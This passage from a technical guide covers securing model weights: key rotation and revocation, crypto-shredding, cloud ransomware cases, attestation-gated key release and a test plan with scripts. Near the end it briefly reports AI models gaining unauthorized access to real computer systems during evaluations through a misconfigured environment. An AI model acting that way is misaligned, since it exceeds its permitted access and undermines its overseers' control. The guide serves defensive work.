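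When a model is secret, its signature file can leak information because the manifest is in plaintext. Anyone who has a public model can compare digests to see which files the two models share. An unchanged tokenizer, for example, could reveal which public model the owner started from. Encrypting the signature file along with the weights prevents this, and serving machines can still read it because they already have the DEK.

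## Rotating, revoking and losing keys

An owner who encrypts the weights must also look after the key-encryption key (KEK). The KEK has to remain usable for as long as anyone needs the model, and the owner must be able to replace it, disable it and eventually destroy it.

### The life of a key

Creating a KEK produces its first version, the secret number used for wrapping. Rotating the KEK adds another version. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, one version at a time is primary, and the service uses it to wrap new DEKs. Each wrapped DEK records which version wrapped it, so older versions have to stay enabled to unwrap older DEKs. The table follows Google's stages, and the other large clouds have similar ones.

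| Stage | Wraps new DEKs | Unwraps existing DEKs | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled and primary | Yes | Yes | |
| Enabled but no longer primary | No | Yes | Make it primary again |
| Disabled | No | No | Enable it |
| Scheduled for destruction | No | No | Restore it before the date, then enable it |
| Destroyed | No | No | None, with one exception for imported keys |

The exception is owners who generated the key themselves, uploaded it and kept a copy. On Google Cloud, they can undo the destruction by importing the same number again. On AWS, they can delete and reimport the number only while the KMS key itself still exists. After that, a new KMS key made from the same number can't unwrap the old DEKs, because AWS ties each wrapped DEK to the specific KMS key that wrapped it.

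### Three operations called rotation

Engineers use "rotation" for three operations that differ greatly in effort and effect:

- Adding a KEK version changes only how the service wraps future DEKs.
- Rewrapping unwraps an existing DEK and wraps it again under a newer KEK or version. The DEK stays the same, so the encrypted files don't change.
- Re-encrypting decrypts the files and encrypts them again under a new DEK, which changes every stored byte.

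The table compares them for the running example, with one encrypted copy in the registry and one in backup.

| Operation | Work for the 140 GB model | After a KEK leak | After a DEK leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a KEK version | None on the files | Protects only models encrypted later | Doesn't help |
| Rewrap the DEK | One KMS call, then replace a file of less than 1 KB in two places | Helps if the thief never obtained the old wrapped DEK | Doesn't help, because the DEK is the same |
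| Re-encrypt the files | Read 140 GB and write 280 GB | Helps if the new DEK is under a new KEK and the thief has no copy of the old files | Helps if the thief has no copy of the old files |

Automatic rotation in a cloud KMS usually creates a new key version without re-encrypting existing data. Fireworks, for example, uses the new version for new data and never re-encrypts existing data, which remains readable. This limits how much future data depends on one version, but a model already in storage stays encrypted under the old version.

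On AWS, rewrapping takes one command, and the plaintext DEK never leaves the KMS:

```sh
aws kms re-encrypt \
  --ciphertext-blob fileb://model-70b-v3.key \
  --source-encryption-context model=model-70b,version=3 \
  --destination-encryption-context model=model-70b,version=3 \
  --destination-key-id "$NEW_KEK_ARN" \
  --query CiphertextBlob --output text \
  | base64 -d > model-70b-v3.key.new
```

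The difference in work between rewrapping keys and re-encrypting files grows with the number of files. For a week of hourly checkpoints, each with its own DEK, rewrapping takes 168 short calls, while re-encrypting means reading and writing about 153 TB.

A KEK held in a hardware security module rarely leaks. More often, someone steals a credential that lets them unwrap DEKs through the KMS. The KEK is still secret in that case, so the owner should revoke the credential and search the key log for the DEKs the thief unwrapped. The owner should treat those DEKs as leaked, and the only remedy is to re-encrypt the weights with new ones. If the KEK has leaked, an AWS customer needs a new key, because AWS keeps every old version usable until the customer deletes the whole key. On Google Cloud, the owner can rewrap the DEKs with a new key version and then destroy only the leaked version.

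In both cases the owner must also delete the old files and the old wrapped DEK, including earlier versions in object storage. A backup in write-once storage can't be changed or deleted until its lock expires, so a thief who has the old DEK and gains access to the backup could still decrypt it. The owner should tighten read access to the backup until the lock expires.

### What happens after the owner disables a key

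Suppose the owner learns at 10:00 that someone is misusing the example model, and disables its KEK.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The KMS starts refusing requests to use the key, usually within seconds |
| From then on | New reads fail, so a serving machine that restarts can't load the model |
| About 10:05 | At Fireworks, cached DEKs expire and running jobs fail |
| When someone detaches a disk | An encrypted AWS disk stops being readable, because the next attempt to attach it fails |
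| When someone stops the servers | Models already in memory stop answering |

The delay with disks occurs because a machine's hardware holds the disk's DEK for as long as the disk is attached and doesn't contact the KMS again, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. Similarly, the ten serving machines in the running example no longer need the DEK once the weights are in memory. Some platforms, such as Google's Agent Platform, stop the model automatically, but an owner who runs the servers has to shut them down as well as disable the key.

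Disabling a KEK affects every model that shares it. To withdraw only version 3, an AWS customer can add a rule to the key's policy that denies decryption when the request carries the label "version 3".

Revoking a key doesn't protect a copy that someone has already decrypted, because the decrypted weights are ordinary files that can be loaded without a request to the KMS. It also doesn't stop a thief who saved the DEK along with the encrypted files, since the thief can decrypt them later without the KEK. Disabling the KEK is therefore most useful before the thief has used it.

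### Deleting a model by destroying its key

An owner who wants to delete a model may not be able to find or erase every stored copy. If all the copies are encrypted, destroying the key makes them unreadable wherever they are. Google calls such data "crypto-shredded". The method also works on files the owner isn't allowed to delete yet, such as a 912 GB checkpoint under a write-once lock, although the owner still pays for the storage.

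It works only under three conditions:

- No other wrapped copy of the DEK exists under a KEK that survives. An owner who rewrapped the DEK for a second cloud has to destroy that copy or its key as well.
- No plaintext copy of the weights or the DEK exists. A compressed 26 GB version that someone made from the decrypted weights is unaffected.
- No backup of the KEK exists. AWS warns customers who keep keys in their own cluster of hardware modules that old backups of the cluster may still contain a deleted key. Deleting an AWS key that stands for one in an external key manager leaves the external key in place.

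Deleting one version is harder when versions share a KEK, because destroying the KEK would make all of them unreadable. The owner can either give each version its own KEK or destroy every copy of one version's wrapped DEK and keep the shared KEK. Deletion is easier to prove with separate KEKs, because the KMS logs a key's deletion, but there is no equivalent log confirming that a wrapped DEK is gone from every backup.

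Destroying a key also takes time. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* lists a default waiting period of 30 days, after which the key can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 more. An owner who promises a customer that a model will be gone within 60 days could miss that deadline, even though the customer can no longer read the files.

An owner can also use encryption to withdraw a model it wants to keep, as OpenAI did with its internal research model in July 2026. The same conditions about copies apply. OpenAI had locked down the weights of that model's family by July 23, but found another checkpoint still in use on July 29. It later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys.

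### How owners lock themselves out

Deleting the only encryption key for a model's weights makes them unrecoverable, whether the deletion is deliberate or accidental. Write-once storage doesn't prevent this, because a backup encrypted with that key can't be decrypted without it.

People often delete a key by accident because it looks unused. In 2026, AWS began showing when each key was last used, with records starting on April 23 in most regions. A key that hasn't been used for months may still be needed. A server that hasn't restarted since May has made no key requests since then, and the key for a backup may go unused for years until someone needs the backup.

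A KMS outage does less immediate harm. AWS commits to 99.999 percent availability for its KMS, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Models in memory keep running through an outage, but machines can't start. That matters most when a whole region fails, because the owner then wants to start servers elsewhere but can't unwrap anything with a key that exists only in the failed region. Jobs that depend on a cached DEK also fail if the outage outlasts the cache.

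Removing a permission can have the same effect as losing the key. An administrator tidying up permissions may not recognize the provider's service account that decrypts the files, and may remove its access. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK) for sandboxes*, the isolated environments in which Agent Platform runs code then can't start, resume or save their state until someone restores the permission. The mistake is easy to reverse but can take a while to diagnose, because the files and the key are both intact.

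### Extortion with an attacker's key

Criminals have already used S3's customer-supplied keys for extortion. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 13, 2025), by Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection, describes a group Halcyon named Codefinger. The group used stolen or publicly exposed AWS credentials that could read and write files in S3, and re-encrypted the files under its own key. AWS didn't store that key and logged only an HMAC of it, from which nobody can recover the key. The attackers then set the files to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note in each folder.

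Halcyon knew of two victims. SC Media reported that both were software developers that build on AWS, and that the attacks had begun in December 2024. AWS confirmed the technique in *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects*, which described a rise in bulk copy operations that overwrote files with copies encrypted with a new key. AWS said the attackers had not exploited a flaw in its systems and that its automatic defenses had already stopped a high percentage of attempts, but it gave no figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the technique was never widespread.

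CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), a government alert, noted that victims whose storage kept earlier versions of each file could restore them. Halcyon had written ten days earlier that victims had no known way to recover their data without paying, which was too pessimistic for this group. An attacker with broad enough permissions can delete the earlier versions too, unless a lock prevents it.

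Encrypting the example model before upload would not have stopped this attack. The attackers only needed to overwrite the stored bytes, not read the weights, so they could have encrypted the owner's encrypted files again with their own key. The role table helps more because no ordinary role can overwrite a released version, and the owner could restore the files from the locked backup.

Amazon has since made the feature harder to abuse. In November 2025 it added a setting that blocks customer-supplied keys for a whole bucket, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types* (2025), and in April 2026 it turned the block on by default, as described earlier. The default doesn't cover new buckets in the Bahrain and United Arab Emirates regions, according to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*. Anyone with permission to change a bucket's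 encryption settings can turn the feature back on. An owner with many accounts can prevent this with an organization-wide rule that blocks the feature, which an attacker who controls only one account can't change.

The change blocks one route, but an attacker who can read and write files can still encrypt them on another computer and upload the result, or encrypt them with a KMS key from the attacker's own AWS account. Elastic's *AWS S3 Object Encryption Using External KMS Key* is a ready-made alert for the second method. Datadog Security Labs reports that customers can still supply their own keys on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

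A case on Azure shows how a waiting period can defeat this kind of extortion. Microsoft (2025) describes an attack by a criminal group it calls Storm-0501, which had gained control of a large company's cloud administration. The group copied the company's data, then deleted storage accounts and snapshots, removing as many of the locks that blocked deletion as it could. It encrypted some of the remaining storage under a new customer-managed key and then deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so the victim could retrieve it. The waiting period did not protect the data that the group had already copied or deleted.

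### Waiting periods and other safeguards

When an owner asks to destroy a key, all three large cloud providers disable it immediately but wait before destroying it. This gives the owner time to notice the failure and reverse the decision.

| Cloud | Allowed wait | Default | Who sets the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days | Whoever schedules the deletion, within any limits in the policy |
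| Google Cloud | 24 hours to 120 days | 30 days | Whoever creates the key; nobody can change it later |
| Azure | 7 to 90 days | 90 days | Whoever creates the key vault; nobody can change it later |

The Azure figures are guaranteed only if the owner has turned on purge protection, which is off by default. Without it, Microsoft explains, a user with the right permission can "purge" a deleted key immediately. Many Azure services, including storage, require purge protection before they will use a customer's key. That requirement doesn't apply to an owner who encrypts weights before upload, who has to remember to turn the protection on.

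On AWS, a careless or hostile administrator can choose the shortest wait. A statement in the key's policy can prevent that, using a condition that AWS provides:

```json
{
  "Sid": "RequireFullWait",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "NumericLessThan": {
      "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays": "30"
    }
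  }
}
```

AWS has another condition that blocks the deletion of any key used within a chosen number of days. The sample policy AWS published in 2026 also applies it to disabling, with a limit of 365 days. In an emergency, an owner who had copied that sample would have to edit the policy before disabling a key in regular use. Applying the condition only to deletion is better.

Under the role table, the separate key administrator needs a second approver to change key rules, so one person can't remove these statements. Scheduling a key's deletion should also take two people. One person can reasonably disable a key, since that is easy to reverse and speed matters during a theft.

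Alerts should cover scheduled deletions, disabled keys, changes to key policies and removed service permissions. AWS also suggests an alarm for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion. That alarm alone isn't enough for model weights, because if no serving machine restarts during the 30 days, no program tries to use the key and the problem appears only after the key is gone. Before scheduling a deletion, the owner should disable the key and restart one machine for each model still in use. Google advises watching the logs long enough to include rare jobs, such as one that runs every quarter.

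A copy of the key in another region, which AWS calls a replica, protects against a regional outage. The owner must choose a multi-region key at the start, because AWS can't convert an ordinary one. A replica can unwrap the same wrapped DEK, so the owner only needs to keep copies of the encrypted files and the wrapped DEK in the second region. Replicas also raise the minimum wait for deletion from 7 days to 14, because AWS won't start the main key's waiting period until it has deleted every replica. The owner can instead wrap the DEK separately under an unrelated KEK, perhaps at another provider. This also protects against the loss of the first KEK, but a thief then has a second key to attack, and the owner must destroy both keys when deleting the model.

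A restore drill shows whether these arrangements would work. Every few months, an engineer can copy the backup to a clean machine in the second region, unwrap the DEK with the replica, decrypt the 30 files, verify the signature and load the model. The machine should have no access to the first region, so that the drill reveals any hidden dependency on that region, such as a policy file or a login service. The engineer should also use the emergency accounts and approvers that a real outage would require, then delete the decrypted copy.

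## Releasing the decryption key only to approved machines

Encryption at rest stops protecting a model when a machine loads it. The serving job decrypts the 30 files of the running example and keeps 140 GB of readable weights in memory for as long as it runs. Current methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow to use instead. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes several minutes for one pass through a model of about 100 million parameters, one seven-hundredth the size of the example. A chatbot makes one pass for each word or part of a word it writes.

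According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides a physical machine into virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access can read what a running program holds in memory. A model owner who runs the servers can limit that access. But if a bank runs version 3 on its own servers so that its records never leave the building, the bank's administrators control the machines that hold the decrypted weights.

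Ordinary key permissions don't solve this. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a program on Kubernetes usually gets its secrets by presenting a service account, and that the service that issues them trusts the cluster's control software. The bank runs that software, so its administrators could give the approved account to a program that saves the decrypted weights to disk. A contract can forbid this, but the owner has no technical way to enforce the ban.

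### Protected memory and proof of what is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a machine that the processor isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps the key inside the chip, so an administrator who reads that memory from outside gets encrypted data. On servers, a TEE is usually a whole virtual machine.

The GPU needs protection too, because the weights are in its memory most of the time. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes servers that protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them. The running example's 140 GB of weights need more than one GPU, since an H100, a common data center GPU, has 80 GB of memory.

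A TEE is useful to a distant owner only if the owner can tell that it is real and runs the right software. Attestation provides the evidence. As the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software into a value called a measurement. On Intel's version, software that loads later can extend a measurement like this:

new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ H(component))

Changing any component, or the order in which components load, produces a different measurement. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip maker.

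The owner encrypts version 3 before sending it to the bank, and the DEK stays wrapped. Release works as follows:

1. The serving program starts in a TEE and contacts the key broker, the service that decides who gets the key. The broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The program makes a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and, typically, H(challenge ‖ temporary public key). The GPU signs its own report if the owner's policy requires one.
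4. The broker checks the reports against the policy.
5. If every check passes, the broker gets the DEK unwrapped, seals it (encrypts it with the temporary public key) and sends it to the program.
6. The program opens the sealed DEK, decrypts the files, verifies the signature on them and loads the model.

If any check fails, the broker sends no key and the bank has only encrypted files.

| What the broker checks | What a mismatch could mean |
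|---|---|
| Challenge | Someone is replaying an old report |
| Signature and certificates | The report doesn't come from a genuine chip |
| Revocation list and firmware version | The chip is genuine but has a known flaw |
| Measurement | Someone has changed the serving software |
| Debug setting | The host may be able to read the protected memory |
| GPU report | The weights would go to an unprotected GPU |
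| Temporary public key | Someone is passing on a report from another machine |

An owner can use Trustee, an open-source project, instead of writing a broker from scratch. Its documentation, *Architecture*, describes a broker that receives the request, an attestation service that checks the evidence, and a third component that supplies the expected measurements. The broker can then fetch the key from an external KMS or hardware security module.

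Attestation usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow individual answers. The encrypted connection between the processor and GPU does slow the model somewhat, especially when the GPU gets many small pieces of work. NVIDIA reports up to 98 percent of normal performance, but that is its own best-case figure, so owners should measure their own workload.

### Three designs compared

These three designs deal with different parts of the problem, and an owner could combine them.

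| | CryptoTensors | KServe's encrypted models | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of project | File format with an experimental library | Feature of an existing serving system | Vendor's draft specification, with code and tests |
| Main job | Encrypt each tensor separately | Decrypt a model as it arrives | Decide which machines may have the key |
| Where the weights become readable | Ordinary memory, in the published tests | Memory inside a TEE | Memory inside a TEE |

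CryptoTensors, published in December 2025, extends the safetensors format. It gives each tensor its own data encryption key (DEK) and stores the wrapped DEKs in the file's header. The header stays readable so that programs can find and load individual tensors, but a thief can also see the model's structure. Encryption adds about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for a model with 32 billion parameters.

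The header also holds access rules and a digital signature. The loader finds the signing key through a reference in the header, so the owner needs a separate list of accepted keys. The signature covers each tensor's GCM tag but not a digest of its contents. Someone who has a tensor's DEK could therefore change some weights and adjust one 16-byte block to make the old tag match, so the original files still need their own signature.

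Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the whole file but not the keys, and that the key broker is trustworthy. They leave key distribution out of scope. The format therefore protects a stolen file but not a model running on the bank's server. The loader can check a local rule before requesting the key, but an administrator who controls an ordinary machine can edit the loader or read the decrypted tensors from memory. The broker could enforce a rule that requires attestation, but Zhu and colleagues leave demonstrating that combination to future work.

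The researchers tested six models with up to 32 billion parameters. In Transformers, a widely used model library, encryption raised the largest model's loading time from 21 to 108 seconds. In vLLM, a program for serving models, it raised the time from 7.6 to 112 seconds. The paper gives the average vLLM slowdown as about eightfold, but its own results range from 6 to 20 times. Once loaded, the model produced text at nearly the same speed as without encryption.

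Those ratios probably exaggerate the delay in practice. The test server's files were on a hard disk, which would need several minutes to read a model of that size, so the 7.6-second load must have used files already cached in memory. Copying data also took up most of the extra time. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, decryption took 0.055 of 0.41 seconds. At that rate, decrypting the running example would take about 25 seconds, but loading it with the current library would take roughly four minutes.

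CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting a random tenth of them made saving an 8-billion-parameter model take about 5 percent longer. Zhu and colleagues measured time and memory but did not test whether a thief could repair the model using the other nine tenths. Partial encryption makes most sense for a fine-tuned model whose unencrypted tensors are already public.

According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, the downloader in KServe, a Kubernetes serving system, recognizes files in JSON Web Encryption, a standard format for encrypted data, and decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment. KServe has already merged this feature. It works for loose files from object storage and model hubs. Mounted model images allow faster restarts but bypass the downloader, so owners who use them need another way to decrypt the weights.

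Encrypted models still need KServe's proposed digest and signature checks. In a June talk, Entenza (2026) of Red Hat presented a design that combines KServe and vLLM with a key broker and Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each pod in its own protected virtual machine. The design is for proprietary models on premises where the infrastructure administrators have full access to the hardware.

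The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) deals mainly with the decision to release the key. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published it in September 2026. It is one vendor's proposal and still a developer preview, although Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* calls it a standard. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the evidence required. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the broker, both sign the manifest. The broker must also have its own record of which manifest to accept.

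WCM also limits how long a release lasts. The serving program has to renew its permission at set intervals, and if it can't, it must stop answering and wipe the key. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, warns that changing a Python program's state doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The program also needs a clock that the bank can't set back. Wiping the key would achieve little if the decrypted weights stayed in memory.

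The public test suite has 91 checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the links between a model and versions derived from it. In a separate example, Siddique submitted an approved measurement and then a changed one, and the software released a placeholder key only for the approved one.

All 91 checks passed, but they test the logic of OPAQUE's reference code, not the hardware. They use made-up certificate roots instead of the chip makers' and don't verify GPU signatures. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the test suite as a self-test, not independent certification. The public demonstration runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary process. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. That is better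 evidence that the design works on real machines, but it comes from the vendor.

### Objections to relying on attestation

Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential computing chips. If an attacker extracts a signing key from a chip, the broker can't distinguish the attacker's signature from a genuine one, as Help Net Security notes. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (information leaked through timing or similar effects) from what its design protects against. This gap is serious because the bank has the machines and plenty of time to attack them. The owner can require locked, monitored racks. Where the evidence identifies individual chips, the broker can also accept only registered ones, so that a key extracted from any other chip won't work.

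Software flaws can let attackers break the protection without physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a malicious host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD issued firmware updates. A broker that requires current firmware can refuse machines with a known flaw, but it can't protect against unreported flaws or take back keys it has already released.

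Attackers can also target the connection between the two sides. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into connections where a client checks a server's evidence before sending it data. None of the seven tested ways of tying the evidence to the connection stopped an attacker from diverting the data to a compromised machine. WCM encrypts the key to a public key inside the evidence, so a diverted key should be unreadable. Given Sardar's results, an owner should want independent analysis of that step before relying on it.

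Every check ultimately depends on the chip maker, whose certificates show which chips are genuine. Requiring GPU evidence means trusting a second company, since a failure in either chip could expose the weights. The usual reply, that anyone who runs a model already trusts the chips to some extent, is fair for a commercial dispute between a laboratory and a bank, but less so for a government worried about foreign suppliers. According to SC Media, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency is among those questioning whether confidential computing delivers real digital sovereignty.

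The broker is a single point of failure for both availability and security. If it goes down, no new machine can start, and under WCM a long enough outage also stops models that are already running. A short renewal interval lets the owner withdraw a model quickly but leaves less time to repair the broker. Fortanix (2026), which sells key-release software, addresses outages with a cluster of brokers, so that one failure doesn't stop the service. A cluster doesn't stop an administrator from changing the policy to admit a hostile machine. To guard against that, the owner needs two approvals for every policy change and a broker outside the bank's control.

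An approved machine can still leak the weights. A measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so a serving program that has an export function, or a bug that lets a user read memory, still has it after attestation. The owner can review the code, remove remote login and block outgoing connections that the model doesn't need. When a bug is fixed, the owner has to approve the new measurement and withdraw the old one, or the bank could keep running the flawed version. The bank also takes a risk, because it gives its records to software it may not be able to inspect. NVIDIA suggests agreeing on network paths and logging rules, with source review or an outside audit for sensitive uses.

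### When the extra work is worthwhile

Attestation takes considerable work to set up and maintain. Alibaba Cloud lists six steps for deploying a protected vLLM service, including setting up a separate server for the broker outside the cluster. Every update to the serving software changes the measurement, and a machine that restarts before the owner approves the new measurement can't load the model.

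A customer-managed key with narrowly restricted roles is usually enough for weights on the owner's servers, or in a cloud account whose provider the owner trusts. The owner already controls who administers the serving machines, and reducing the number of administrators takes less work than running a key broker. A laboratory that plans for hostile insiders among those administrators has a stronger reason to add attestation.

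Attestation is most useful when valuable, unpublished weights have to run on machines that someone else administers, such as the bank's servers or a national cloud. The owner should first ask whether the bank could use the model over a network instead, because the weights would then stay with the owner. If it can't, attestation makes it much harder for the bank's administrators to copy the weights. Attestation is not enough protection against a customer who can and will attack the chips themselves, and an owner who expects such an attack should not send the weights.

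## Testing whether the protection works

To find out whether a control works, a tester has to attempt what it should prevent and check that the attempt fails. A cloud settings page that shows encryption is on, or a policy that allows only two roles to decrypt the weights, is evidence only that the control exists.

A control can be in place for months without working. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the contractors' chats until April 2026. Someone could probably have found the gap by sending a harmless test prompt that the filters should have blocked through the contractors' system. A signature check on stored weights can fail in the same way.

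Reviewing the settings is still necessary because a test covers only the identities and files the tester tries. If a cloud account has 300 identities, the tester can try the eight roles in the role table but has to check the policies to see whether any other identity can read the files.

Testing a model's answers shows only how it behaves, and no amount of such testing can establish whether the right files are running. Microsoft and NVIDIA make this point in guidance quoted by Help Net Security.

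### Setting up the tests

Every attempt to read the weights that should fail needs a matching one that should succeed. AWS can report a misspelled file name as "access denied", so a tester who mistypes it could conclude that no role can read the weights. Successfully reading the file with the same typed name under an authorized role rules out a misspelled name.

Each test should change only one thing. If the tester alters a file and signs it with the wrong key, a refusal doesn't show which problem caused it.

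The tests should run in the production environment where that is safe, because a staging environment often has different permissions. A faulty test model can go through the production deployment process as long as no user traffic reaches it. Disabling a real model's key is too risky, so that test needs its own key and a small test model under the same policies.

A tester who could take on all eight roles would have every permission in the role table, including both halves of each duty split between roles. It is safer for each role's usual holder to run that role's part of the test while the tester watches.

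### The test plan

| Test | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Read one byte of a version 3 file under each role | Only the serving job, the release signer and an approved emergency session succeed | An extra reader has a broad or forgotten permission; a missing one could cause an outage |
| Try to decrypt under the emergency role, which can read the stored files | The KMS refuses, and the downloaded file is unreadable | The key policy is too broad, or someone uploaded the file unencrypted |
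| Change one byte in a test copy and deploy it | The server doesn't start, and the log shows a failed signature check | Nothing checks the files, or a script ignores the result |
| Deploy version 2 with its genuine signature | The signature passes, but the version check stops the deployment | An attacker can bring back a withdrawn model |
| Deploy an unaltered copy signed by an unapproved identity | Verification fails because of the signer | The verifier accepts anyone's signature |
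| Disable a test key and time the loss of access | New key requests soon fail, and running servers stop within the planned time | A copy of the key exists elsewhere, or no one has arranged to stop the servers |
| Restore version 3 from backup on a clean machine | The signature passes and the model answers prompts | The backup lacks a file or key, or depends on a system that may be down |
| Trace one server start through the storage and KMS logs | About 140 GB of reads and one key request, all from the serving account | Logging is incomplete, or the machine loaded the model from somewhere else |

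#### Reading and decrypting

This script tries to read one byte under each role. The profile names stand for sessions that the role holders have already started:

```sh
file=model-70b/v3/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors.enc
for role in training researcher serving-v3 signer \
            storage-admin key-admin auditor emergency; do
  if aws s3api get-object --profile "$role" --range bytes=0-0 \
       --bucket example-weights --key "$file" /dev/null \
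       >/dev/null 2>error.txt
  then echo "$role: read"
  else echo "$role: no read"; cat error.txt
  fi
done
```

On AWS, reading one byte takes the same permission as reading the whole file, so the test can read a single byte instead of copying the weights. The training profile should belong to a different run from the one that produced version 3. The tester should run the script from the serving network, then rerun the serving job's line from another network, where it should fail. The serving account should also fail to read version 4, and the emergency role should fail until someone approves the session.

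For the decryption test, the emergency role downloads one encrypted file and the wrapped DEK, then asks the KMS to unwrap it:

```sh
aws kms decrypt --profile emergency \
  --ciphertext-blob fileb://model-70b-v3.key \
  --encryption-context model=model-70b,version=3 \
  --query KeyId --output text

head -c 1000000 downloaded.enc | grep -a -c '"dtype"'
```

The KMS command should fail with an access-denied error. An invalid-ciphertext error probably means that the tester mistyped a label, so it doesn't show whether the permissions work. If the request wrongly succeeds, the `--query KeyId` option keeps the plaintext DEK from being printed on the screen.

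The last line searches for a word that appears in every ordinary safetensors header, so it should find nothing in an encrypted file and give a count of at least one for an unencrypted model. This search can reveal that someone uploaded a file in plaintext, even when the settings page shows "encrypted" because of default cloud encryption.

#### Deploying the wrong model

To test the signature check, the tester changes the last byte of a weight file:

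```python
with open("test-copy/model-00030-of-00030.safetensors", "r+b") as f:
    f.seek(-1, 2)
    byte = f.read(1)[0]
    f.seek(-1, 2)
    f.write(bytes([byte ^ 1]))
```

The last byte is part of the weights, so a file with that byte changed still loads if nothing checks it. A change to the header might crash the loader, which could be mistaken for a successful check.

To test the signature check, the tester should make the change before encrypting the test copy. Altering the encrypted file is also a useful test, but the GCM tag check should fail before the signature check runs. A third test, with the signature file missing, shows whether the server still starts when it can't check the signature.

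The test with an unapproved signer should use files identical to the real ones and a mathematically valid signature. If the owner uses ordinary keys, the tester can sign with a temporary key pair. If the owner uses keyless signing, the tester should sign a harmless test model from an unapproved account, because the public log keeps the entry permanently.

After each refusal, the tester should deploy the correct version 3 in the same way, because a deployment system that rejects every model would pass all the negative tests.

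#### Timing the loss of access

The tester disables the test key and records when the KMS first refuses a request, when a restarted server first fails to load the model, and when a running server stops answering. Suppose the KMS refuses after four seconds, but the running server still answers an hour later. The key is working as designed, but the emergency plan lacks a step to shut down the servers.

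The test should stop timing only when the KMS reports that the key is disabled. A network fault also makes requests fail, so a script that stops at any error could record too short a revocation time.

The time people take to respond is also worth measuring. If the emergency call comes at 02:00 and the person allowed to disable the key answers at 02:40, that 40-minute delay matters far more than the four seconds.

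#### Restoring and tracing

A backup program's success message shows only that it wrote some bytes. The restore drill described earlier tests whether those bytes, the wrapped DEK and the permissions are enough to run the model again. The tester should record the total time and how long each step took. If a restore takes six hours but the download takes only a few minutes, most of the delay may come from finding approvers or repairing permissions.

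To trace a read, the tester restarts one serving machine and notes the time. The storage log should contain reads of the 30 weight files, the smaller files and the wrapped DEK. The KMS log should contain one decryption request with the label "version 3". Because the owner encrypts these files before upload, the storage service makes no key request, so the tester has to match the two logs by account, session and time. Giving each machine's session a unique name makes the matching much easier.

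The tester should then pick a random decryption request from the past month and try to trace it back to a server start or another approved task. A request that can't be traced could come from a thief, or from an engineer whose program nobody listed.

This requires a complete storage log. AWS delivers server access logs only on a best-effort basis, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody read the file. CloudTrail, AWS's main audit log, is the better source once the owner has turned on recording of individual file reads.

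#### Looking for routes the plan omits

Owners should also check whether files can leave the serving network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models had reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Trying to contact an outside address from inside that environment could have revealed the connection. For weights, the tester can try to send out a large file of random data and see whether the network blocks it and who receives an alert.

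All these tests cover failures that the owner has thought of. Hired outside attackers can find others, and RAND (2024) listed this kind of third-party red-teaming among its priorities for AI laboratories. RAND said that none of its priority measures was in wide use at the time, although laboratories could adopt all of them within a year.

The deployment and read tests take little effort, so the deployment tests can run automatically with every release and the read tests after every change to permissions. Restore and key tests disrupt more people, so running them every three to six months is more realistic.

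### Measures to follow over time

A test gives a result for one day. Five measures can show whether protection is getting weaker between tests.

| Measure | How to count it | Goal for the running example | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities able to read plaintext | Accounts that can both read and decrypt version 3, plus administrators of the serving machines | The serving account, the release signers and as few administrators as possible | Ten people sharing one account count as one |
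| Number of copies | Inventory entries, checked against a search of storage | Two stored copies, if servers keep the weights only in memory | The search may miss compressed versions and downloads |
| Share of deployments verified | Server starts with a successful check, divided by all starts in the deployment record | 100 percent | The result is always 100 percent if the total comes from the verifier's own log |
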